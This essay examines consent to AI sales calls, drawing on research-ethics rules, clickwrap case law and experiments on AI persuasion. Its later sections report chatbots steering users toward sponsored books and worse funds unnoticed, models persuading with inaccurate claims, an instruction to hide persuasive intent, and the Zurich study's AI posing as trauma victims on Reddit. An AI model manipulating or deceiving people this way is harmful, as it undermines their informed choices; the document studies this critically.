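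The Common Rule, the main set of US regulations protecting research participants, has allowed broad consent since its 2017 revision for storing and reusing samples and information that can identify the donor. The form must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the studies that researchers carry out. It must also state which samples or information they may use, how long they may keep them, whether they may share them and what kinds of institution might do the research.

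Unless researchers plan to tell a participant about each study, the broad consent form has to warn her that they won't, and that she might have refused some of those studies. If she declines to give broad consent, an ethics board cannot later waive consent for research on her identifiable samples. When a new study relies on broad consent, a board also has to confirm that the consent covers it.

Like Dougherty's evidence account, the reasonable-person requirement depends on what the form supports, not on what the company or laboratory privately meant. Maria's form would have trouble meeting it, because the form set no limits on the subject of a call and nothing beside the box warned her that she might dislike some of the calls it allowed.

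### The case for broad consent

Broad consent has three main attractions. The donor knows the limits of what she is agreeing to, even if she doesn't know the details. People independent of the researchers examine each study and can often spot risks she would miss. It also saves everyone a lot of work, since a laboratory with 100,000 samples would otherwise have to trace 100,000 people for every new project, and losing those who didn't reply could distort the results.

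The Havasupai case complicates the argument from independent review. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* reports that the university's ethics board had approved studies of both diabetes and schizophrenia, but that members of the tribe said nobody had made the schizophrenia research clear to them. A board can approve a study that donors would hate, particularly if the board looks mainly for physical risk and breaches of privacy. For example, a paper on ancient migration injured nobody and did not need to name anyone, but it deeply offended the people whose blood was used for it.

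Surveys suggest that such objections are common. Tomlinson and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Concerns and the Willingness to Donate to a Research Biobank*, surveyed about 1,600 US adults on giving samples to a biobank, which stores them for research. At first, 68% were willing to give blanket consent. Willingness fell after the researchers described seven possible uses that might raise moral concerns, such as developing safer methods of abortion. The respondents objected to contributing to research they considered wrong and were not worried about being hurt themselves.

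*Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research* (Sanderson et al., 2017) reports a larger experiment that seems at first to point the other way. It randomly assigned 13,000 people from 11 US healthcare systems to read about one of three imaginary biobanks. One had tiered consent and controlled data sharing, another had broad consent and the same controls, and the third had broad consent and open sharing. About 66% of people said they would take part, whichever version they read. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, so people who like research may have been overrepresented.

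The two findings are compatible. Each person in the larger experiment saw only one biobank, so they couldn't compare it with another, and "broad consent" is a fairly mild phrase. Tomlinson's respondents read about particular uses. People may readily accept a general permission and still object to some of what it allows. So even if most customers ticked the box on Maria's web page, the insurer would learn very little about how many would welcome a loan offer.

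### Dynamic consent and its critics

Dynamic consent tries to solve this problem by showing people the particular uses. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye et al., 2015) proposes an online interface where participants can see how researchers are using their samples, change their choices and decide how often the project contacts them. Participants who trust the researchers can still give broad consent, while those with stronger views can decide case by case. Under this model, the Havasupai donors would have learned of the migration research before it began and could have refused.

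Steinsbekk and colleagues (2013), in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, doubt that dynamic consent would be an improvement. They worry that regular personal contact encourages the "therapeutic misconception", in which participants mistake research for medical care intended to benefit them. They also think dynamic consent shifts the ethical assessment of a study from a review board to individuals, who are usually less well placed to make it. They would keep broad consent and use modern communication to inform donors better.

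Repeated requests can also cause fatigue. A person who receives forty a year may start approving them unread, which would give researchers forty poor consents instead of one. This is less of a concern on a phone call, where Maria would face perhaps two questions, one about life insurance and one about the loan, each at a time when she could easily say what she wanted.

Software can already follow something like this procedure. *Consent Understanding and Verification for Personalized Assistive Systems*, by Jaggi, Carli and colleagues, presents a design for a health assistant that divides its consent terms into short sections with examples. The user accepts or rejects each section before the service begins. Later, the assistant asks questions, such as how long a given period lasts, to check that she still understands what she accepted. If the developers change the terms, the assistant shows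 her the new ones the next time she connects, then waits for her answer.

The design's one serious limitation is that the assistant stops working if the user rejects any section. A patient who wants help with her diet must also agree to share her data for another purpose, so dividing up the terms makes them easier to understand without giving her more choice. Jaggi and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated prompts could pressure people into agreeing. An insurer using this design would have to change it so that Maria could refuse the loan and still get her car quote.

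### When researchers have to ask again

US researchers don't have to go back to participants every time a study changes. Under the Common Rule, they must normally get a review board's approval before changing an approved study, but they may act at once to remove an immediate hazard to participants, much as a surgeon may in an emergency. Where appropriate, the consent form must promise that researchers will tell participants about significant findings that might affect their willingness to continue. People who joined a study as children generally have to consent for themselves if it is still going on when they become adults.

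Researchers who want to use identifiable samples in a way the original consent doesn't cover need either new consent or a waiver from the board. The board can grant a waiver only if, among other conditions, the research carries minimal risk and they could not practicably do it without the waiver. Difficulty reaching people therefore helps researchers justify a waiver, but an agent already on the phone with Maria could never claim that difficulty.

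Researchers can often avoid the question of consent by removing names and other identifying details. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that US regulators have treated research on such samples as outside the rules on human subjects. But it adds that research can still harm a group if the samples keep the group's label, and that donors may feel betrayed by a use they never expected. Removing names from the Havasupai samples would not have made the migration studies more acceptable to the tribe. Similarly, an insurer that removes Maria's name from her recording before using it to train its next agent protects her privacy, but still doesn't know whether she objects to that use.

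### When an AI takes the consent

So far, the conversation has been a way to fix problems with the form. Hospitals and universities are now considering whether an AI could hold that conversation. *Augmenting research consent* (Allen, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024) examines the use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to inform people about clinical trials and obtain their consent. In a hypothetical example, a patient called Ari takes an app home, questions it with her partner over several days and then enrols. She could ask it anything, at any hour and in her own language, and the app would produce a transcript.

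The risks are similar to those in Maria's call. The model might state something false, leave out an important fact because Ari never asked about it, or miss the hesitation that a human researcher would see on her face. A drug company could also design it to nudge people into a trial. Allen and colleagues suggest that the model should be no more and no less persuasive than a human researcher seeking consent, but they concede that it is hard to measure whether its persuasion is acceptable. Enrolment rates depend on too many other things, and participants may not notice that the model has influenced them.

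Most jurisdictions require a review board to approve consent materials beforehand, but a board cannot approve replies that a model has not yet written. Allen and colleagues propose that the board approve a base script, which the model could adapt to each person, and a core set of facts that every participant must receive. The model could check its answers against an approved database. Researchers could audit a random sample of transcripts and take over if a conversation went wrong.

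Review boards approve the information sheet and the consent form, but they largely leave the consent conversation to the individual researcher, and usually nobody records it. An AI with an audited transcript could be more accountable than the researcher it replaced, but only if someone reads the transcripts. A research team that reads all of them loses much of the time it hoped to save.

Allen and colleagues compare five arrangements, from an AI that supplements the usual process to one that replaces both the information sheet and the researcher. They rate full replacement low on accountability and feasibility. They rate a hybrid, which lets participants use both human and AI help, best overall, although it is more work to run. These ratings are judgments, not trial results. They recommend that researchers remain fully accountable for the consent even if the model makes a mistake. The GMC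 takes the same position on doctors who delegate the explanation to a colleague.

### Broad consent without a review board

The company can borrow from research practice by describing what the AI agent's call might cover in words that a reasonable customer would understand, offering separate boxes for separate subjects and asking for consent again when the purpose changes. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) apply the last practice to AI systems that model a particular person's mind. In one example, a clinic builds a model of a patient, Diego, to predict how he would respond to treatment. They argue that nobody should reuse the model to assess him for insurance without a new justification, a new review and his renewed consent. Maria's answers about her income and debts deserve similar treatment if the company wants to use them for a purpose other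 than the one she gave them for.

Independent review is much harder to apply to AI agents. A donor who gives broad consent lets other people decide the details, which is reasonable partly because a board with no stake in the result will review each study. Sales and support agents usually have no such independent reviewer. The company writes the playbook, chooses the goal and decides which transcripts to read. Its compliance staff may check that the agent obeys the law, but they work for the company, and the law leaves most of the conversation unregulated.

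Without such a board, a box that permits "marketing calls" works more like blanket consent than broad consent, however carefully the company words it. An insurer could bring it closer to broad consent by paying an outside body to approve the topics and tactics the agent uses and to audit a random sample of its calls. That body would need the power to stop the agent from bringing up loans, and would have to review the agent again whenever the company retrained it.

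## Does clicking "I agree" show that anyone agreed?

So far we have assumed that Maria decided something when she ticked the box. But most people who accept terms online have not read them, and companies know this. US courts often hold customers to such terms anyway, but their reasons apply better to a refund policy than to permission to sell someone a loan.

### How much people read

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Students could skip the privacy policy by clicking to join, and 74% did. No one could skip the terms of service, which should have taken about 16 minutes to read, but the median student spent 14 seconds on them. The terms stated that NameDrop would share users' data with the US National Security Agency and take their first-born children as payment. About 93% of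 the students agreed to the terms, and the researchers concluded that 98% had missed these clauses.

The 98% figure is probably too high. According to Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, nine students expressed concern about the child clause. Others may have noticed it and taken it for a joke, since no court would enforce it. The reading times are stronger evidence that students didn't read the terms, because nobody can read several thousand words in 14 seconds.

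A follow-up study, *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022), tested 500 Americans aged 50 and over, an age group that often reports worrying about privacy. More than three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 83% accepted terms that included giving up a kidney. The privacy policy also let NameDrop switch on a user's microphone at any time without further notice, and only one person mentioned that. In a separate part of the survey, participants said they had spent 12 minutes or more reading the terms of real social networks. So if Maria's insurer asked her whether she had read its terms, her answer would be poor evidence.

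*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used browsing records of people shopping for real software, since people signing up for an imaginary website have little to lose. The final version of the study covers 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler) found that making a licence more prominent had little effect on how many people read it, and that people who did read it were just as likely to buy when it was one-sided.

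Some economists argue that a few careful readers can protect everybody else, because a seller that can't tell readers from non-readers has to offer everyone decent terms or lose the readers' business. But in an early version of their study, Bakos and colleagues estimated that providing one buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support, would cost sellers more than losing every reader. Sellers might still behave well to protect their reputations, and software licences may not be typical. But the argument is weaker still for AI agents, because an agent can tell customers apart. It could drop the loan when a customer asks what she agreed to, and carry on with one who doesn't ask.

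People also could not realistically read everything. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor found that the policies of 75 popular websites had a median length of about 2,500 words, which takes about ten minutes to read. They extrapolated from weekly and monthly figures to estimate that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would therefore take about 40 minutes a day, or 244 hours a year, with an estimated range of 181 to 304 hours. Many documents are longer than the policies they measured. *Designing for Understanding* (2026) reports that the terms of social media services average more than 6,000 words.

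### Checking whether people understood

In a newer experiment, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app (*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, 2026). The parents saw the app's privacy policy in one of six designs and then took a six-question quiz, in which five correct answers counted as understanding. Those who saw plain text spent a median of ten seconds on it, and 17% passed. Of those who also saw timed slides explaining the main terms, 42% passed on the first attempt, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

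Three designs let parents consent whatever their quiz score. With those designs, 97.3% of the parents who failed the quiz consented, compared with 96.9% of those who passed. A company looking only at its log of consents could not have told which parents had passed. Asking parents whether they understood the terms wouldn't have helped much either, since 85% of the whole sample said they did.

The other three designs blocked consent until the parent passed, with one chance to review the material and try again. Even in the group with slides, only 26 of 48 parents passed within two attempts. An insurer that required this standard might turn away almost half its willing customers. The exact numbers may not apply to real purchases, because the parents were imagining the decision and about three-quarters of the people who started the study dropped out.

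Maria had a much easier reading task, because the sentence about marketing calls was beside her box and would have taken only a few seconds to read. These studies give us little reason to assume that she missed it, but they do make it doubtful that she would have followed a link to find out who the "partners" were, or read a page explaining what the agent might say.

### When a click binds

US courts don't normally require a company to prove that a customer read its terms. The leading test comes from the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). Fluent, a marketing company, ran websites that offered gift cards and free samples in return for people's contact details. Two women each clicked a large green "continue" button. A sentence in tiny grey type above the button stated that the visitor agreed to terms including mandatory arbitration, which sends disputes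 to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Fluent and another firm then allegedly called or texted hundreds of thousands of people to sell debt relief. When the women sued under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), the companies tried to enforce the arbitration clause.

The court held that unless a company can show that the customer actually knew about the agreement, it must prove that the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and that the customer did something, such as ticking a box, that unambiguously showed assent. Fluent failed to prove either, because its notice was barely legible, its links did not look like links, and clicking "continue" didn't show that anyone was accepting a contract. The court put the burden on website owners because they control the design of the page.

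Judges can apply this test to the same screens and disagree. In the Ninth Circuit case *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), Katherine Chabolla had bought a trial subscription to ClassPass, which gives access to gyms, and sued over charges that resumed after the pandemic closures. ClassPass invoked an arbitration clause in its terms. Three screens had mentioned those terms in small type. According to one, she agreed to them "by signing up", but its button read "Continue", and the button on the last screen read "Redeem now". The majority held that she had never unambiguously agreed. Judge Jay Bybee, dissenting, thought she had received three conspicuous notices and agreed three times.

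Courts call a ticked "I agree" box a clickwrap and usually enforce it. They rarely enforce a browsewrap, where the site claims that people accept its terms just by using it. ClassPass's design fell between the two, in a category courts call a sign-in wrap. Goldman (2025), in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, calls this classification "trash" and would abandon it. Courts haven't settled on one approach to sign-in wraps. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* (2025) contrasts *Chabolla* with *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream*, a Fourth Circuit decision from the same year that favoured the company. The Ninth Circuit followed *Chabolla* in April 2025, but one judge urged it to reconsider its approach, according to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*.

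Maria would probably lose if she argued that she had agreed to nothing. She ticked a box next to the relevant words, which is stronger evidence of agreement than anything Chabolla did, and stronger than the click below a notice that a Wisconsin judge accepted in the American Home Shield case. She would have a better argument about anything the company put behind a link, such as a definition of "partners" that included lenders.

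The test is close to Dougherty's evidence account of consent, because it depends on what the customer's conduct reasonably showed rather than on her private thoughts. But *Berman* and *Chabolla* were about whether a contract existed, so a company that passes the test still has to show that the contract covers what it did.

### The defence of terms nobody reads

The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn gave the best-known defence of unread terms in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He conceded that buyers do not agree to the individual clauses of a standard form. He argued that they agree to the few terms they have negotiated, to the broad type of transaction, and to "any not unreasonable or indecent terms the seller may have on his form", provided those terms do not change the reasonable meaning of the negotiated ones.

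Llewellyn called this "blanket assent", but it has limits that blanket consent in medicine lacks. It is closer to broad consent in research, though without a review board. The idea is plausible for a lot of small print. Someone buying a washing machine needs some rule about late delivery, doesn't want to study the alternatives, and can reasonably let the shop choose it.

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of US law influence judges, adopted a similar limit in section 211 of its *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981). A customer who signs a standard form generally accepts its terms whether or not she has read them. But a term is not part of the contract if the company had reason to believe that she would have refused to sign if she had known about it. The official commentary lists signs of such a term, including that it is bizarre or oppressive, or that it defeats the main purpose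 of the deal. NameDrop's claim to people's children would fail under this rule. The rule has limited effect in practice because courts outside Arizona have seldom used it except in insurance disputes.

Margaret Jane Radin rejects blanket assent in *Boilerplate* (2013). She argues that people can't agree to terms they don't know exist, and that lawyers now use the word "assent" so broadly that it no longer describes a choice. Her political objection is that when every company in an industry uses the same form, the form can take away rights that a legislature gave millions of people, such as the right to sue in court.

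In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that making companies disclose more doesn't work, because people face far too many disclosures to use them, however clearly each one is written. This undermines the usual compromise, in which companies keep their forms but must explain them better. But Ben-Shahar defended boilerplate in a review of Radin's book, arguing partly that terms favouring the seller can keep prices down.

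### A clause permitting "AI-powered communications"

Suppose Maria's insurer had also included a clause in its linked terms by which customers accept "AI-powered communications from us and our partners". Llewellyn's approach supports some uses of this clause. Maria wanted a quote, and the insurer had to deliver it somehow. If an AI agent reads her the price and answers questions about it, the clause settles a detail she could sensibly leave to the company.

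The washing machine buyer leaves the delivery rules to the shop because her purchase needs some delivery rules. Maria can get a car insurance quote without any rule about loans, so the insurer would be using the form to obtain her attention and financial details as extras. Even someone who accepts blanket assent therefore has reason to deny that it covers the loan.

Section 211 gives a slightly different answer, because it depends on what the company had reason to believe about its customers. An insurer could cheaply test what its customers would accept by showing some visitors a prominent line reading "An AI agent may use what it hears on the call to offer you loans" and counting how many still ticked the box. If most refused, the company would have strong evidence that it was relying on a permission people would not knowingly give. If most accepted, Maria's objection would be weaker, though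 people may also tick the box without thinking about the line, even when it is prominent.

However, section 211 only removes terms from a contract. Maria objects to what the company did under the words "AI-powered communications", which are not bizarre in themselves. A vague clause could therefore stay in the contract where a candid one would be removed. Under a long-standing rule of contract law, judges can interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it. A judge could then read the clause as covering a machine that delivers the quote but not one that probes Maria's debts.

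Radin would say that Maria agreed to neither the linked terms nor the words beside the box, since she never saw the clause. That seems right about the linked terms but too strong about the words beside the box. Radin's political objection is also weaker here than against arbitration clauses, because Congress expressly allowed people to consent to artificial-voice calls. It would be stronger if every insurer required the same permission before giving a quote, since nobody could then shop for car insurance without giving up the Act's protection. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would doubt that adding the word "AI" to the form helped anyone. Ma and colleagues partly support them, having found that parents who understood the terms consented at almost the same rate as those who did not.

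### Two companies that relied on old terms

For a week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 users without telling them. It showed some people fewer posts containing positive words and others fewer containing negative ones, to see whether this affected the emotions they expressed in their own posts. Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who led the study, put the effect at only about one emotional word in every thousand.

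When Kramer and two colleagues published the results in 2014, they wrote that users had agreed to Facebook's data policy, "constituting informed consent for this research". Forbes then reported that the policy had not mentioned research until four months after the experiment. The journal published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent.

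Even if the word "research" had been there in time, it would have been a weak defence. A user who reads that a company may use her data for research will probably imagine somebody analysing what she has already done, not the company changing what she sees to alter her mood. An insurer that relies on the word "communications" has the same problem if its agent uses the sound of a baby to make a customer anxious about life insurance.

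Disney's terms, by contrast, appeared broad enough to cover a later dispute. Kanokporn Tangsuan, a doctor with severe allergies, died in October 2023 after eating at a pub in a Disney shopping and dining complex in Florida. Her husband, Jeffrey Piccolo, sued, alleging that staff had assured the couple her food was safe. Disney asked the court to send the case to arbitration because Piccolo had accepted its terms when he signed up for a trial of its streaming service in 2019, and again when he used its website to buy theme park tickets in 2023. It said the terms covered all disputes with the company and its affiliates. Disney dropped the request in August 2024 after a public outcry, so no court decided whether its argument was sound.

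Disney's retreat is evidence of what the public thought was fair, not of what the law is. But the case is a good test of Llewellyn's view. Someone starting a streaming trial might well leave the rules for billing disputes to the company. It is hard to believe he was also letting the company decide how he could sue over his wife's death. Maria's loan is a less extreme example, since car insurance and loans are both financial products, but the insurer would still be applying words she accepted for one transaction to another.

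### Terms that change after the click

A company may also change its terms after a customer has accepted them. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned AI companies that it may be unfair or deceptive to start sharing customers' data or using it to train AI, and to tell customers only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to the terms or privacy policy. The FTC had brought similar cases long before, including one in 2004 against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, for applying a looser privacy policy to information the company had already collected.

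The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in a 2007 contract case involving the phone company Talk America. It held that a customer was not bound by new terms the company had only posted on its website, because he had no duty to keep checking for changes. If Maria's insurer added "AI-powered communications" to its terms the day after she ticked the box, it could not safely rely on the new wording when it called her.

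The FTC appears to have gone further in 2026, in complaints about a service called Active Listening, which its sellers advertised as using voice data from inside people's homes. The companies had claimed that consumers opted in by accepting the terms of various apps. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), clicking through mandatory terms is not "opt-in consent" for such an invasive service. Maria's call differs because she knew she was on the phone. But the statement suggests that the insurer would struggle to justify analysing the sounds of her home by pointing to a general clause she had to accept.

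None of these rules deals with a company that leaves its terms alone and retrains its agent to sell harder.

### When software ticks the box

Maria might ask her own AI assistant to find a cheap car insurance quote, and the assistant might tick the box for her. Such assistants have already led to litigation. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its shopping agent had improperly accessed customers' accounts and disguised its automated browsing as human activity. Perplexity disputes the allegations.

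An assistant's click can bind its user. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) cites section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that almost every US state has adopted, which lets electronic agents form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed the terms. According to *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025), the ordinary rules on representatives lead to a similar result in European law. The software has no legal personality, so its acceptance counts as the user's if it stayed within the authority she gave it. If it went further, she is generally not bound, unless the other side could reasonably rely on the appearance of authority.

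On that approach, a lot depends on how the insurer designed its form. If the assistant couldn't get a quote without ticking the box, Maria's request arguably authorised the tick. If a second, optional box gave permission for calls about loans, the assistant had no reason to tick it and probably no authority to. If one box covered both permissions, the assistant had to accept the loan calls to get the quote. It is uncertain whether that would amount to Maria's "prior express consent" under the TCPA, because she would have said nothing to anyone about calls.

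Software could solve the reading problem, since it can read 6,000 words in seconds. It might also revive the economists' argument about careful readers. If millions of assistants rejected forms that bundled loan calls with car quotes, insurers would have a reason to separate the two. Assistants would need to identify what their users object to and prioritize it over finishing the task.

Kadaboina wants assistants to keep better records. He once built a system that proved which version of a company's terms each user had accepted, and found that the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. He now proposes that an agent record whether it understood and disputed each clause, and later log which clause it checked before each action. These records would make it much easier to find out what the software had done, but they would not show that Maria wanted the calls. To show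 that, her assistant could use the simplest arrangement Rida describes, in which the software prepares a decision and the user confirms it. The assistant would fill in the form, show her the sentence about marketing calls, and leave the box for her to tick.

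## Does an agent's power to persuade weaken the consent?

Suppose Maria read the sentence beside the box, understood it and ticked the box herself. Three days later she is talking to an AI agent whose developers built it to get people to say yes. Does anyone need her consent to persuade her? Does agreeing to a call include agreeing to persuasion? Does her yes count if the agent talked her into it?

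### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp drew the standard distinctions between persuasion, coercion and manipulation in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). A persuader appeals to reasons the other person can weigh for herself. A coercer makes a credible threat so severe that she can't resist it. Manipulation is influence that falls between the two, such as misleading her or working on her feelings in a way that bypasses her understanding. Faden and Beauchamp thought persuasion never takes a decision out of someone's control, coercion always does, and manipulation does to varying degrees.

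Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more narrowly in *Online Manipulation* (2019), as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions.

If the agent tells Maria that a policy would pay off her mortgage if she died, it gives her a reason. If it invents a midnight deadline, it manipulates her on either definition. The two definitions can give different results when it asks, "What would happen to that little one without you?" Faden and Beauchamp could call this manipulation if it works through fear rather than understanding. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would ask whether Maria could see what the agent was doing, for instance that it asked because it had heard a baby.

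Manson and O'Neill treat consent as waiving a norm that would otherwise forbid an act. On their account, reasoned persuasion needs no consent, because no general norm forbids offering a competent adult reasons. Manipulation does breach a norm, but people sometimes waive it. People who pay to see a magician, for example, want to be misled and know what sort of tricks to expect. Agreeing to "marketing calls" is hard to read as a similar invitation to play on a mother's fears.

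### How AI changes minds

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed an issue with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points.

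Many of the facts were wrong, which makes it less reassuring that the models persuaded people by giving them reasons. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Lying doesn't seem to be what made the models persuasive, though, since telling one of them to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. The number of claims best predicted persuasion, and the models that made the most claims tended to get more of them wrong.

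People are bad at noticing false claims in conversation. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. If Maria hears twenty claims about loans and can't check them, she may feel well informed without having understood much. Her consent may then not meet the information condition for valid consent, even if nobody set out to manipulate her.

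Many people worry more about an AI that knows who they are. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had people debate either another person or GPT-4 in short online debates. In the 2025 version, which covered 900 people, when GPT-4 had personal details such as its opponent's age and politics, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were about 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those details, GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising the conversation on a far larger sample, and none added more than one point.

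The larger study suggests that tailoring a pitch's wording to a new mother adds less persuasive power than we might fear. But Maria's agent also used the sound of the baby to choose what to sell, and neither experiment tested the effect of that.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. That would help Maria argue that accepting a recording is not accepting a conversation. But Ma, Han and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for phone calls in *Monologue vs. Dialogue*. In their telemarketing experiment with 90,000 people, a recorded monologue drew an 18% higher response rate than an AI dialogue. Voice agents have improved a great deal since then, so this result may no longer hold.

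### When the AI has something to sell

People give up nothing when they change a political opinion in a survey. Two experiments from 2026 are more like Maria's call because people had to choose a product.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 frequent readers pick an e-book from a catalogue. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. Because the sponsored books were random, their quality can't explain the difference. Fewer than one in four of the people the chatbot had steered reported noticing any bias.

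The stakes were low, and only about a third of participants chose to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. Participants the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it, which is some evidence that the chatbot had given them reasons they still accepted after learning about the sponsorship.

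A bad investment is harder to defend in that way. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One fund charged 2 units per contribution and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. Before any growth or loss in the index, someone contributing 100 units each time keeps (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 units of each contribution in the first fund and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 in the second, so the second is better whatever the market does. For contributions of 66 units or less, the first is always better.

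The adviser promoted a fund chosen at random. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how many did so after advice.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Untrained person paid on commission | 80% | 49% |

A full and honest comparison of the fees could not have recommended the worse fund. So when the chatbot promoted that fund and the share of investors choosing well fell by almost 30 points, it was swaying them with something other than good reasons. The same chatbot also helped investors when it was promoting the better fund. Maria can't tell from the conversation whether an agent is steering her towards the better product or the worse one. However, the funds differed by only a couple of per cent and the investors had only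 a few pounds at stake, so we can't assume that people would be as easy to steer towards a real loan.

### Does it help to know that it is an AI?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems such as chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. A few days before that date, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether knowing this makes people harder to persuade.

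In one experiment, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that represented "a campaign promoting this policy". One group saw no label, and the chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points out of 100. A second group saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and their opinions moved by 13.1 points. A third group saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points.

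The plain label probably failed because nearly everyone in the unlabelled group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) likewise found that labels had no significant effect on the persuasiveness of written policy messages, although almost 95% of the people shown an authorship label believed it. Earlier results were more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI.

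On the phone, people may not already know that they are talking to an AI. An Australian radio presenter talked for several minutes to "Daniel", who cold-called as an estate agent's assistant, before realising that it was an AI, according to the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). In *Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 study of sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, a bot sold as well as proficient staff when customers weren't told what it was, but telling them at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who were told became curt and judged the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Telling customers later in the call reduced sales less, which gives companies a reason to delay.

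The effect of disclosing that an agent is an AI may have shrunk as people have got used to AI. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found that disclosure lowered response rates by about 11% among 11,000 Chinese truck drivers contacted by a freight platform. In Tannenbaum's trial, the web agent Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant throughout and matched human chat staff.

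Telling people about a commercial interest has reduced a chatbot's influence less than showing them its instructions. Greubel and colleagues told investors that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which choice would earn it, and the chatbot was no less influential. Salvi and colleagues labelled each sponsored book, but the share of people choosing one fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not statistically significant.

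The instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people included an order to conceal the goal. Reading that order might make anyone suspicious, so a company that honestly disclosed its sales aims might lose less influence. The participants also knew from the start that they were talking to a campaign. Maria is in a similar position, because she knows from the word "marketing" what sort of call to expect but not how the agent will conduct it.

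### What someone accepts by agreeing to persuasion

Maria agreed to *marketing* calls, so she can't complain merely because the agent tried to sell her something. A customer who had agreed only to a reminder about her renewal date could complain about that. But a person can welcome persuasion and still object to the method, as a secret experiment on Reddit showed.

Members of the forum r/changemyview post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and publicly credit anyone who changes their mind. In April 2025, its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over several months. In some comments, the AI claimed to be a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second AI model first guessed the member's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from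 their old posts. The users had not given informed consent, but the researchers told the AI in its instructions that they had, *New Scientist* reported.

A draft paper estimated that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The researchers said that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment, and that they had checked every comment before posting it. The moderators replied that the forum forbids undisclosed AI comments and that its members had not come to be experimented on. They also complained that the ethics committee had reviewed arguments based on general values, and that the team had then switched to personalised ones without going back to it.

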